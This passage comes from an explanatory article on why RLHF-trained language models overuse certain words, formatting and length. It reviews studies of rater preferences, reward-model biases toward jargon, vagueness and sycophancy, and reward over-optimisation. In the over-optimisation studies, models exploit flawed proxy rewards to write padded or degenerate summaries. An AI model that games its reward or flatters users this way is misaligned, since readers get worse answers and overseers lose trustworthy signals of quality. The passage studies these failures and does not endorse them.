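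The lean against the overused words came from 15 pairs in which the abstract containing them used "delve" in its first sentence, as in "This study delves into". Participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time in these pairs (p = 0.023 against the controls) and about 48% of the time in the remaining 15. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They present the result as exploratory, partly because they had fewer usable ratings than planned.

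The design also put the words at a disadvantage. If a paper's findings don't exceed anything, forcing "surpasses" into its abstract makes the abstract worse. Participants may have disliked the awkward fit rather than the words themselves.

### A second experiment without the best-known words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, addressed both problems. They first gave the opening halves of 9,853 abstracts to the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 and compared the continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, an increase of 8,342%. The percentage is so large partly because Base used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. Small counts also put subject terms such as "radar" and "theanine" near the top of the list of words that increased. The list as a whole is more reliable. Instruct used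 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of those were also more frequent in its continuations than in the real second halves, which humans wrote.

Llama Instruct wrote 500 abstracts from keywords for each of 50 papers. The researchers kept those of 90 to 110 words and removed any that contained one of the 21 words from the first study, because raters might recognise those words. They scored the remaining 8,710 abstracts by how many of Instruct's favoured words they contained, giving more weight to words whose use had grown most. For each of 30 papers, they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length. This time no words had to be forced into the text, because the model had produced them itself.

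Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. They excluded 187: 158 for failing attention checks, 18 for answering implausibly fast and 11 for completing too few items. The other participants gave 4,039 ratings and chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

A simple test finds the preference for the words significant (p < 0.01), but it treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. The researchers also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the significance they report for it is for a comparison of the choice share with zero rather than with 50%. The regression's standard error implies a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%. A slight preference for the words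 is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

"Nuanced" may have put raters off, as "delve" did. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data and call for more evidence, but if the pattern is real, people may stop liking these words once they notice them.

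The researchers suggest that paid raters might favour such words because raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters may also skim unfamiliar text and take a learned-sounding word as a sign of quality. If so, the same people might prefer plainer writing given time to read properly.

### Can a slight preference explain so large an increase?

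A model may use a word heavily even if raters only slightly prefer it. If raters choose one response over another 52.4% of the time, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 2.6 at β = 10 and by about 120 at β = 50. Training on an accurate reward could therefore produce increases as large as the 84-fold rise in "nuanced". These figures are only illustrative, because the 52.4% applies to abstracts that differed in several words, and participants did not favour "nuanced" itself.

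The experiment also gives some evidence against an overshoot. The high-scoring abstracts were extreme cases, chosen from an average of about 174 abstracts per paper, so they probably contained more of the favoured words than Llama Instruct normally uses. If raters' preference peaked at a single level of use and the model's normal level were far above it, participants should have tended to prefer the low-scoring abstracts. However, the experiment left out the best-known words, which readers seem most likely to find excessive. Each participant also rated at most 20 pairs, which may be too few for a repeated word to become tiresome.

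Raters' choices may not have been the main source of the overused words. The differences between Base and Instruct reflect every stage of later training, including training on example responses. *The One-Word Census* (2026) separates these stages by comparing open models' answers to short prompts, such as "Pick a word", with those of 105 other models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the other models' most common choice rose from 23% to 54% during training on examples. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the model's answers little. One-word answers are a narrow test of vocabulary, but the result shows that comparing Base with Instruct cannot isolate the effect of raters' choices.

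Models also overuse words with some of the same meanings in other languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news articles with human text. In the English sample, forms of "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the model's text and 16 times in the human text. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), Juzek found that the model overused a verb with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. English-speaking raters could still be responsible for this overuse if a preference learned in English carries over to other languages.

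### Phrases that are correct but unneeded

How often people use a phrase is a crude guide to how often it is warranted, because people and models may be writing about different things. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) instead examined whether each use of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" had a purpose. Five commercial models used the phrase 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers.

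The phrase "not X, but Y" is useful when the reader has reason to believe X. For example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has just upgraded the CPU and seen no improvement. The words "not the CPU" are unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the CPU, and repetitive if the answer has already ruled it out.

A language model applied this test to 307 contrasts written by models, and the researchers audited its labels. The correction was useful in 45.9% of cases, correct but unneeded in 52.8%, and wrong or misleading in 1.3%. Of 33 contrasts written by people, 63.6% were useful and 33.3% were unneeded. This is good evidence that the models used contrasts more often than was warranted. Peng and colleagues did not ask people whether they liked the unneeded contrasts, which can make a sentence sound more emphatic, so the level of use that raters like most is unknown.

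The em dash is a weaker example of excess. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in essays by GPT-4.1 and 9.1 in essays by Claude Opus 4.6. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so both models were within the human range.

Freeburg proposes that models learn to use dashes from web text full of headings and lists, and that raters then reward the organised style that results. The study contains no ratings to test whether raters reward this style. In the one direct comparison of a model before and after tuning, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.5 dashes per 1,000 words to none. Developers may also deliberately adjust how often models use dashes. Freeburg notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that the company did this with ChatGPT in response to users' preferences.

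### Bold type, lists and emoji

There is better evidence that raters like formatting, because public votes cover many thousands of formatted answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous models. Its regression adjusted for which models wrote the answers. The figures below show how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

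| Feature | Adjusted for other formatting | Also adjusted for length and language |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |

After all the adjustments, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type would win about 52.6% of otherwise even contests. The estimate for lists was no longer statistically significant. As in the Chatbot Arena analysis, much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them. It is impossible to tell from the votes whether people liked the bold type itself or whether better answers tended to use it. Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that varies the formatting while keeping the content fixed.

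The French voters also favoured answers with more varied vocabulary. An increase of one standard deviation in variety, measured within stretches of 50 words, raised the odds of winning by 16.8%. Repeating a word within a short passage lowers this measure, but using the same word once in every answer does not.

The votes contain one hint that models may use too many lists. An extra standard deviation of lists lowered the odds of winning by 5.4% in contests between top-rated models, but raised them by 13.8% in contests between low-rated models. Top-rated models tended to format more, so their voters may have already had as many lists as they wanted. But bold type and headers each raised the odds by more than 13% in the same top-rated contests. Zilinskas and colleagues report no margin of error for these estimates, which are not adjusted for length.

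Bold type also mattered less in longer conversations. After all the adjustments, its advantage was 15.8% when people voted after a single message and 3.1% when they voted after several. People may tire of formatting as it accumulates, or rely on it less once they have seen how each model responds to follow-up questions. Users decided whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may also have differed in other ways.

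Like the Chatbot Arena regression, this one cannot locate a peak in raters' preferences. But the researchers also analysed shorter and longer answers separately, and found that an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among the shorter answers and by only 6.3% among the longer ones. Splitting the answers by their amount of bold type or number of lists could show whether raters' liking for formatting also levels off.

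### How a few comparisons can change a model's formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found similar preferences in Chatbot Arena votes, where winning responses more often contained bold type, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's choices generally favoured these features more strongly than the human votes did, and also favoured emoji and links, which the human votes did not. The researchers then tested how easily models could learn such a preference in training.

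The researchers took preference data and removed every example containing the format under study. They then added pairs that were identical except that only the chosen response had the format. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 further matched pairs for each format.

Without the added data, the reward model favoured the version with a list 51.0% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88.0%.

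These results are less surprising given that the only pairs containing the format were the ones the researchers added, and all of those favoured it. In ordinary data, some raters would choose the plain version, which would counteract the preference for the format. The experiment still shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference from very few comparisons if nothing contradicts them. This could happen with a rare feature that only a handful of raters judged.

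Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. Every trained version used more bold type and more lists than the original, and training with a reward model that had a stronger preference for bold type produced more of it. Even training with the reward model without added data increased both, although that model had almost no preference between otherwise identical answers with and without lists. A likely reason, described by the covariance theorem, is that answers with lists may have scored well for other qualities.

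In a further test on a model that used less formatting, formatting increased more when the researchers repeatedly scored new responses from the model as it changed than when they trained it on a single batch of its earlier responses. This is direct evidence that selection can increase formatting. However, nobody rated the trained models' answers, so the experiment does not show whether people would have found the formatting excessive.

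The researchers also trained reward models to score format separately from quality, so that a developer could discard the format score. Discarding it reduced the preference for bold type from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy on a standard test. But if people do prefer some bold type, a reward model that is indifferent to formatting is inaccurate and would lead to less bold type than they want.

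### When readers recognise the style

How much people like a style may change once they associate it with AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some participants who had first found a text compelling felt it lost its warmth when they learned that AI had helped write it. The researchers grouped 132 responses under "awkward style", and found that features that seemed non-human could prompt harsher judgements. These readers already knew about the AI, so they may have been looking for faults.

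The reactions to "delve" and possibly "nuanced" suggest that a familiar word can have a similar effect without any disclosure. If so, the frequency that raters like most can fall while the model stays the same. Even if training matched a model perfectly to the preferences of raters who found "delve" impressive, the model could later use the word too often for readers who had learned to distrust it.

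Developers may respond to complaints about overused words, but other words can replace them. Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model. "Delves" fell from 183 uses per million words to 23, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have begun to react against overused words, but warn that differences in method could explain the changes.

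Of these words and formats, "delve" comes closest to a demonstrated overshoot. An abstract rarely needs it, since "examines" would usually do, and participants tended to prefer abstracts that didn't open with it. If any use of the word made an abstract less appealing to them, ChatGPT-3.5 exceeded both the warranted level and the rater peak whenever it used "delve". But the abstracts with "delve" also contained other words that ChatGPT had been told to include, and any of these could have put participants off. Participants also made their choices after "delve" had become notorious, so their dislike is poor evidence of what raters wanted when OpenAI trained the model.

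## Do reward models and automated judges value these traits more than raters do?

In the worked example on answer length, the straight-line reward produced an overshoot because it kept adding points for extra words after raters had stopped liking them. If real scorers (reward models and automated judges) have the same flaw, an overshoot is better evidence of over-optimisation. Researchers can check for the flaw without training a language model, by comparing people's and scorers' ratings of the same pairs of responses.

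Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five traits: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each trait, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer twice, following the RATE protocol, so that people and scorers had one version with more of the trait and one with less. The questions used for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

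Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. For four traits, the raters were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions concerned language-technology research, so they knew what the study was testing. The study evaluated four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three automated judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

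### Skew and miscalibration

The study measures skew, the percentage of pairs in which a scorer prefers the response with more of the trait, and compares it with human skew, the same percentage for the human majority votes. It also measures miscalibration, the percentage of pairs in which the scorer and the human majority prefer different responses.

Suppose ten pairs test jargon. People prefer the response with more jargon in pairs 1 and 2, and a reward model prefers it in pairs 2 to 6. The human skew is 20% and the reward model's skew is 50%. The reward model disagrees with people on pairs 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so miscalibration is 50%. If the reward model had instead preferred more jargon only in pairs 3 and 4, its skew would match the human skew, but it would still disagree with people on four of the ten pairs.

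### Results for the five traits

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs overall.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. This resembles the pattern in which reward keeps rising in a straight line past the level raters prefer most. The human result contrasts with PRISM and the legal comparisons, where people tended to prefer longer answers. Those longer answers often had more content, whereas GPT-4o was told to change only the length, so much of what it added was probably padding.

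People preferred the response with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and reward models preferred it in 47.5%. If the reward models had picked that response at random 47.5% of the time, they would have disagreed with people on about 49% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half, so their preferences apparently did not distinguish the few uses of jargon that people liked from the many they disliked.

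Miscalibration was also above 50% for vagueness, where the reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. For a question about how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions, people chose an answer that discussed particular kinds of model, while the reward models chose one that touched on a series of broad topics, each under its own label. The labels also made the vague answer look more structured, which may be partly why the reward models chose it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, a 2026 paper on testing automated judges, reduces one source of this mixing of traits by excluding pairs with large differences in length when it tests traits other than length.

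The reward models and people largely agreed about structure, disagreeing on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. Most of the agreement arises because both chose structure so often, since random choices at those rates would have produced disagreement on only about 19% of pairs. The published instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a printing mistake, but if the researchers used that instruction, the two versions would have differed much less in structure than intended.

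For sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, whereas the automated judges reported earlier chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

The raters' majority vote is an uncertain standard for length and sycophancy. The published agreement rates imply that, after excluding pairs without a majority, all three raters chose the same response in only about 16% of length pairs and 22% of sycophancy pairs. If raters chose between the two responses at random, they would all agree 25% of the time, though they could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. With votes this divided, even a scorer that perfectly predicted the wider public's preferences would often disagree with the majority of three raters.

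Skew also ignores how strongly a scorer prefers a response. Suppose that in every pair, 55% of raters would choose the sycophantic response. An accurate reward model would always score that response slightly higher, so the model's skew would be 100%. Majorities of three raters would favour the sycophantic response in only about 57% of pairs. The automated judges' high skew for sycophancy could therefore partly reflect a slight preference that people share.

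This objection does not explain the results for length and jargon. People usually disliked more of these traits, so an accurate scorer should have exaggerated that dislike and had a lower skew than theirs. The reward models instead had a much higher skew. *DynaCF* (2026) does take strength into account. It rewrites the preferred response to neutralise features such as formatting, verbosity or tone, then records how much that response's score lead over the rejected one changes.

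### Why the correlations have opposite signs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in a trait between two responses with which response people or a reward model chose. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. If each pair had one response with the trait and one without, in random order, these correlations would mean that people chose the response with the trait 44% of the time and the reward model 68% of the time.

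The researchers describe the traits as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. The difference in sign is more important, because the reward model tended to favour traits that people, on average, slightly disliked. Structure was an exception, since people clearly liked it.

As with length, a reward model can learn to reward jargon because jargon accompanies something better in the training data, such as a writer's expertise. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. A model that has learned this will still reward jargon when GPT-4o adds it to an otherwise similar answer, while people just find the answer harder to read.

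### Who labelled the training data?

All four reward models learned from the same public collection, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe. Bharadwaj and colleagues call its preferred responses "human-chosen", but most of the choices came from other models. In the first version of the collection, the sources were:

| Source of the preference label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
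| ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| People, according to Liu and colleagues | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

Even the 17% appears too high, because it includes 6,709 pairs from WildGuardMix, a dataset about harmful requests. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *WildGuard* that models wrote responses that either complied or refused, GPT-4 labelled the training data, and people checked a sample of 500. Liu and colleagues then marked refusal as the preferred response to harmful requests and compliance as the preferred response to harmless ones. Without these pairs, only the 7,221 from HelpSteer2, about 9% of the collection, have human preference labels. The proportion is similar in the slightly smaller version used for the four reward models.

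The 54.4% for jargon and the 65.5% for structured formatting therefore probably mostly reflect the choices of ArmoRM and GPT-4, unless the sample contained an unusually large share of HelpSteer2. The reward models may have accurately learned a preference for jargon already present in the labels. Their scores would still be wrong by human standards, and training a language model on them could still make it overshoot what raters prefer. But the experiment is weak evidence that learning from human choices creates this distortion.

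### Teaching reward models to like the traits less

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response showed a given trait and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen response to the altered one. They used 750 to 1,000 new pairs for most traits and 500 for sycophancy.

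On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the reward models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The reward models' results on RewardBench, a standard test, hardly changed. The effects differed considerably by trait, as these changes in percentage points show, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Trait | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
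| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The repair clearly improved agreement with people only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer version much less often, but their agreement with people barely improved. If every changed choice went to the shorter version, about 9 points of the 15-point drop were corrections and 6 were new mistakes.

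Miscalibration rose for structure and sycophancy, though chance could explain both increases. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The reward models' scores had already matched people's preferences on structure and had favoured sycophancy slightly less than people did. The new pairs always penalised both traits, so they pushed the scores away from people's preferences. To avoid this, a developer would need to know how much of a trait people like before deciding how far to reduce its score.

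### From a faulty score to an overshoot

These experiments show that reward models misjudge some responses, but not that any language model overshoots, because the researchers deliberately exaggerated the traits and did not train a language model on the scores. For jargon, for example, they asked GPT-4o for "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon", which probably produced more of it than an ordinary answer would contain. If a model almost never writes that way before training, there is little for training to amplify. The sycophancy pairs were milder, because GPT-4o was told not to be "over the top", so they show little about how people or scorers judge extreme flattery.

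Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that results on a fixed set of test responses are not enough to determine whether correcting a reward model will succeed. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting language model. The reward model, correction and test results are the same, yet training on the corrected reward improves the answers in some cases and worsens them in others.

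They also found an unwanted side effect when they trained Llama 3.2 3B with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. As they increased this penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84% while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. One possible reason is that a length penalty discourages the model from using words to express doubt.

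Corrections can also fail in ways that an overall average doesn't show. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones. Training and best-of-N sampling compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed this new bias.

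### Do automated judges reward length or information?

A judge that prefers longer answers may be responding to the information in them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that the quality a judge perceives in an answer has two parts, desirability and "information mass". Desirability covers traits such as correctness, consistency and tone. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

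They tested this with GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval. GPT-4's own answers, made three times as long by repetition, won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details lost by a wider margin. As Dubois and colleagues also found, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and concise answers lost to them. Prompting GPT-4 for a detailed, relevant and logical answer raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%.

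A language model trained with a judge like this would gain little from repeating itself but could gain from adding more facts, examples and qualifications. It could then give more accurate, relevant information than readers want. Hu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words on whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one. A single example cannot show how often this happens, and entropy does not measure whether information is useful to a reader.

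The researchers controlled for length by comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. Models trained with DPO still improved on their earlier versions, but by less than on the ordinary test, so part of their apparent improvement came from writing longer answers.

### Fitting a curve to length and reward

The worked example assumed a reward that rises linearly without limit. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead used a small neural network to learn how reward varies with length. They trained a reward model on human choices from HH-RLHF, then trained the network to predict the reward model's scores from response length alone.

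The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. A language model trained on such a score would gain much less from extra length after 100 tokens than in the straight-line example. However, the curve combines different responses to different prompts, so it could be flat because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores on some questions and lower scores on others. The curve also covers only the reward model's scores, and the researchers did not measure a human curve to compare it with.

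They then retrained the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores as unrelated as possible to the network's predictions. Their accuracy figures suggest that people chose the longer response in roughly 58% of test pairs. The original reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, chose it in about 65%, and the corrected one in about 57%. For a second reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B, the figure fell from about 69% to 54%. Both original models chose longer responses more often than people did, but this could happen even if their scores were accurate, because always choosing the higher-scoring response can turn a slight majority among raters into a larger one.

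Zhao and colleagues also trained language models with DPO, using each reward model to choose between existing pairs of responses. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average answer was 254 tokens long after training on the original reward model's choices and 174 after training on the corrected one's. GPT-4 preferred the answers to a fixed baseline's 61.7% of the time with the original reward model and 67.3% with the corrected one, even without any adjustment for length. This suggests that the original reward model had led to longer answers without making them better. But the answers may also have differed in other ways, and no human raters compared them.

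The correction is meant to remove any link between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so removing the link entirely may overcorrect, as discarding a format score may.

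## Do raters turn against a model as it is optimised further?

A reward model that overvalues length does little harm if training stops before the answers get too long. To find out whether training goes that far, researchers can train copies of a model with increasing optimisation pressure, show their responses to raters and plot how approval changes. If approval rises and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, the copies trained past the peak are over-optimised by definition. Researchers can also measure a trait in each copy to see how much of it the model showed when approval peaked.

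Tracking raters' approval as optimisation continues is a more direct test than judging a finished model. It shows the effect of the starting point, because a model that began with overlong answers would gain approval as training shortened them. Raters also judge the responses that training produced, rather than versions edited to exaggerate a trait.

### Summaries that people came to dislike

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran this test in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, with paid contractors as raters.

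The researchers used an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They varied the KL penalty to produce models optimised to different degrees against this reward model, then asked contractors to compare each model's summaries with those written by the posts' own authors. The contractors preferred the models' summaries more often after light optimisation. With further optimisation, they preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward-model scores went with lower approval.

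The decline became severe only under extreme optimisation. With this reward model, penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 (β = 10, 14 and 20) gave divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The paper's examples of over-optimised summaries come from a model with a divergence of 250, so its typical summary had become more than 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable as before training. The study's two main models, trained on later reward models, finished training at divergences of 14 and 18. Contractors preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and the larger model's about 70% of the time.

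At a divergence of 250, the model wrote nearly the same odd message about every post. One Reddit user had summarised their wish to learn gymnastics in 17 words. The model's summary used 34 words, called the user stubborn and demanded a change of "policy". Most of the printed samples accuse someone of stubbornness, contain three question marks in a row and end with a plea such as "pls halp". No summary needs these features, and it is hard to believe that raters wanted them in nearly every one. But the summaries had so many faults that the fall in approval cannot be attributed to any single trait.

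The pleas for help may have come from a small error in the reward model. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, and writers of such posts often want advice. In a separate check, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers were not asking for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the needless question higher about 66% of the time, and a larger reward model did so about 25% of the time. If the early reward model had the same weakness, strong optimisation could have put a request for help in almost every summary. The researchers did not test this explanation.

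### Did length cause the decline?

Training also made the summaries longer, and the main models tended to write close to the task's limit of 48 tokens. The reward models somewhat overvalued length. When people had edited a summary to improve it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time if it was longer, and human judges preferred it equally often. If it was shorter, the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

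Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length by fitting a logistic regression to the contractors' choices, much as Dubois and colleagues later did for AlpacaEval. They estimated that, at equal length, contractors would prefer the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than without the adjustment. Length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over one trained only on example summaries. The researchers made this adjustment for their main models, so it doesn't show whether growing length contributed to the fall in approval under heavier optimisation.

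The same models wrote too little on a different task, summarising news articles. The larger model's summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 314 for the reference summaries, and each extra 100 characters in the model's summaries was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher on a seven-point scale. Although training had lengthened the model's output, its news summaries were probably still shorter than raters preferred.

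Over-optimisation also occurred without a learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to select summaries by ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Raters' approval peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### Replacing the raters with a model

Measuring precisely how raters' preferences change as a model is optimised takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true preferences. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy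 and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for each method of optimisation, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-N sampling: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and a larger b makes the benefit of optimisation wear off faster. (The paper writes them as α and β, but its β is unrelated to the β that measures optimisation pressure here.) For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

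The worked example with a linear reward for length follows the best-of-N formula exactly, with a = √2 and b = 1. Raters' liking peaks at a divergence of 0.5, when answers average 260 words, and returns to its starting level at a divergence of 2, when answers average 320 words.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty was no better than stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score that a model reached at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

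Gao and colleagues suspect that the gold score declined because the proxies failed on responses unlike those they were trained on. Their example is a proxy that keeps rewarding length past the point where it should, as the straight-line reward does. Random errors in the proxy could not easily explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would partly select for lucky errors, but the gold score would still rise on average.

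In a footnote, they add that in other experiments of this kind they had seen optimised models write very long answers "even when a short answer would be preferred". This is the closest the paper comes to reporting an overshoot in length, but the footnote gives no measurements.

No person judged the responses used to plot these curves. The gold model learned from human choices and may share errors with the proxies. If both overvalued length, for example, the gold score would keep rising after people began to dislike the longer answers. Human approval could therefore start to fall earlier than the formulas predict.

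### Later repeats

Several later studies also measured approval without people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates again rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have worsened it, which suggests that other traits also contributed. *RePO* (2025) tested a related method on two open models and also found that GPT-4's approval rose and then fell as training filtered its data more aggressively.

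Developers may be able to delay the decline by updating the reward model as the language model changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the training cycle several times and measured the results against a gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, though the improvement began to level off after three.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which studied whether simulated raters can replace people in developing training methods, also had people judge some of its models. The starting model won 44% of these human-judged comparisons, compared with 51% for best-of-16 sampling and 55% for reinforcement learning, both based on human choices. These figures show that selection helped, but with only one result per method, they don't show where it would have stopped helping. A model trained on simulated choices won only 43%, which is a reason not to rely on a model's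 approval in place of people's.

### Asking the same people two years later

The people who judge a finished model may have different preferences from the people whose choices trained it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by bringing back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated short replies for PRISM in 2023. Their stated preferences had changed little, and 92% agreed that the description they had written two years earlier still fitted them.

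The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and used DPO to train one copy on all the PRISM participants' choices together. They trained a personalised version in a similar way, but it also learned a code for each participant. This code, equivalent to ten tokens of text, goes before the participant's messages. Each code is a different mixture of the same set of components, so the model can apply what it learns from one person to another with similar tastes.

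Participants compared these two models with the original and with a system that received information about them in an ordinary prompt. They did not know which was which. They chose a favourite after one reply, then continued all four conversations and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating compared with original | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
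| Information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |
| Tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters (both tuned models) |
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters (both tuned models) |

Participants still preferred models trained on the choices they and others had made two years earlier. Personalising the models added little to this advantage, so most of the improvement came from preferences that people shared.

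Some of the tuned models' advantage came from their longer replies. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would multiply their odds against the original by about 1.25. The actual figures were 1.31 for the model tuned on everyone's choices and 1.46 for the personalised one. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the original on all three measures of preference, while the other tuned model's advantage shrank much more.

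Over whole conversations, the tuned models wrote 297 more characters than the untuned ones. This figure covers several replies, so it does not mean a typical reply was 297 characters longer. People may also have talked more with the models they liked, which would have increased the total.

### Traits that participants rewarded

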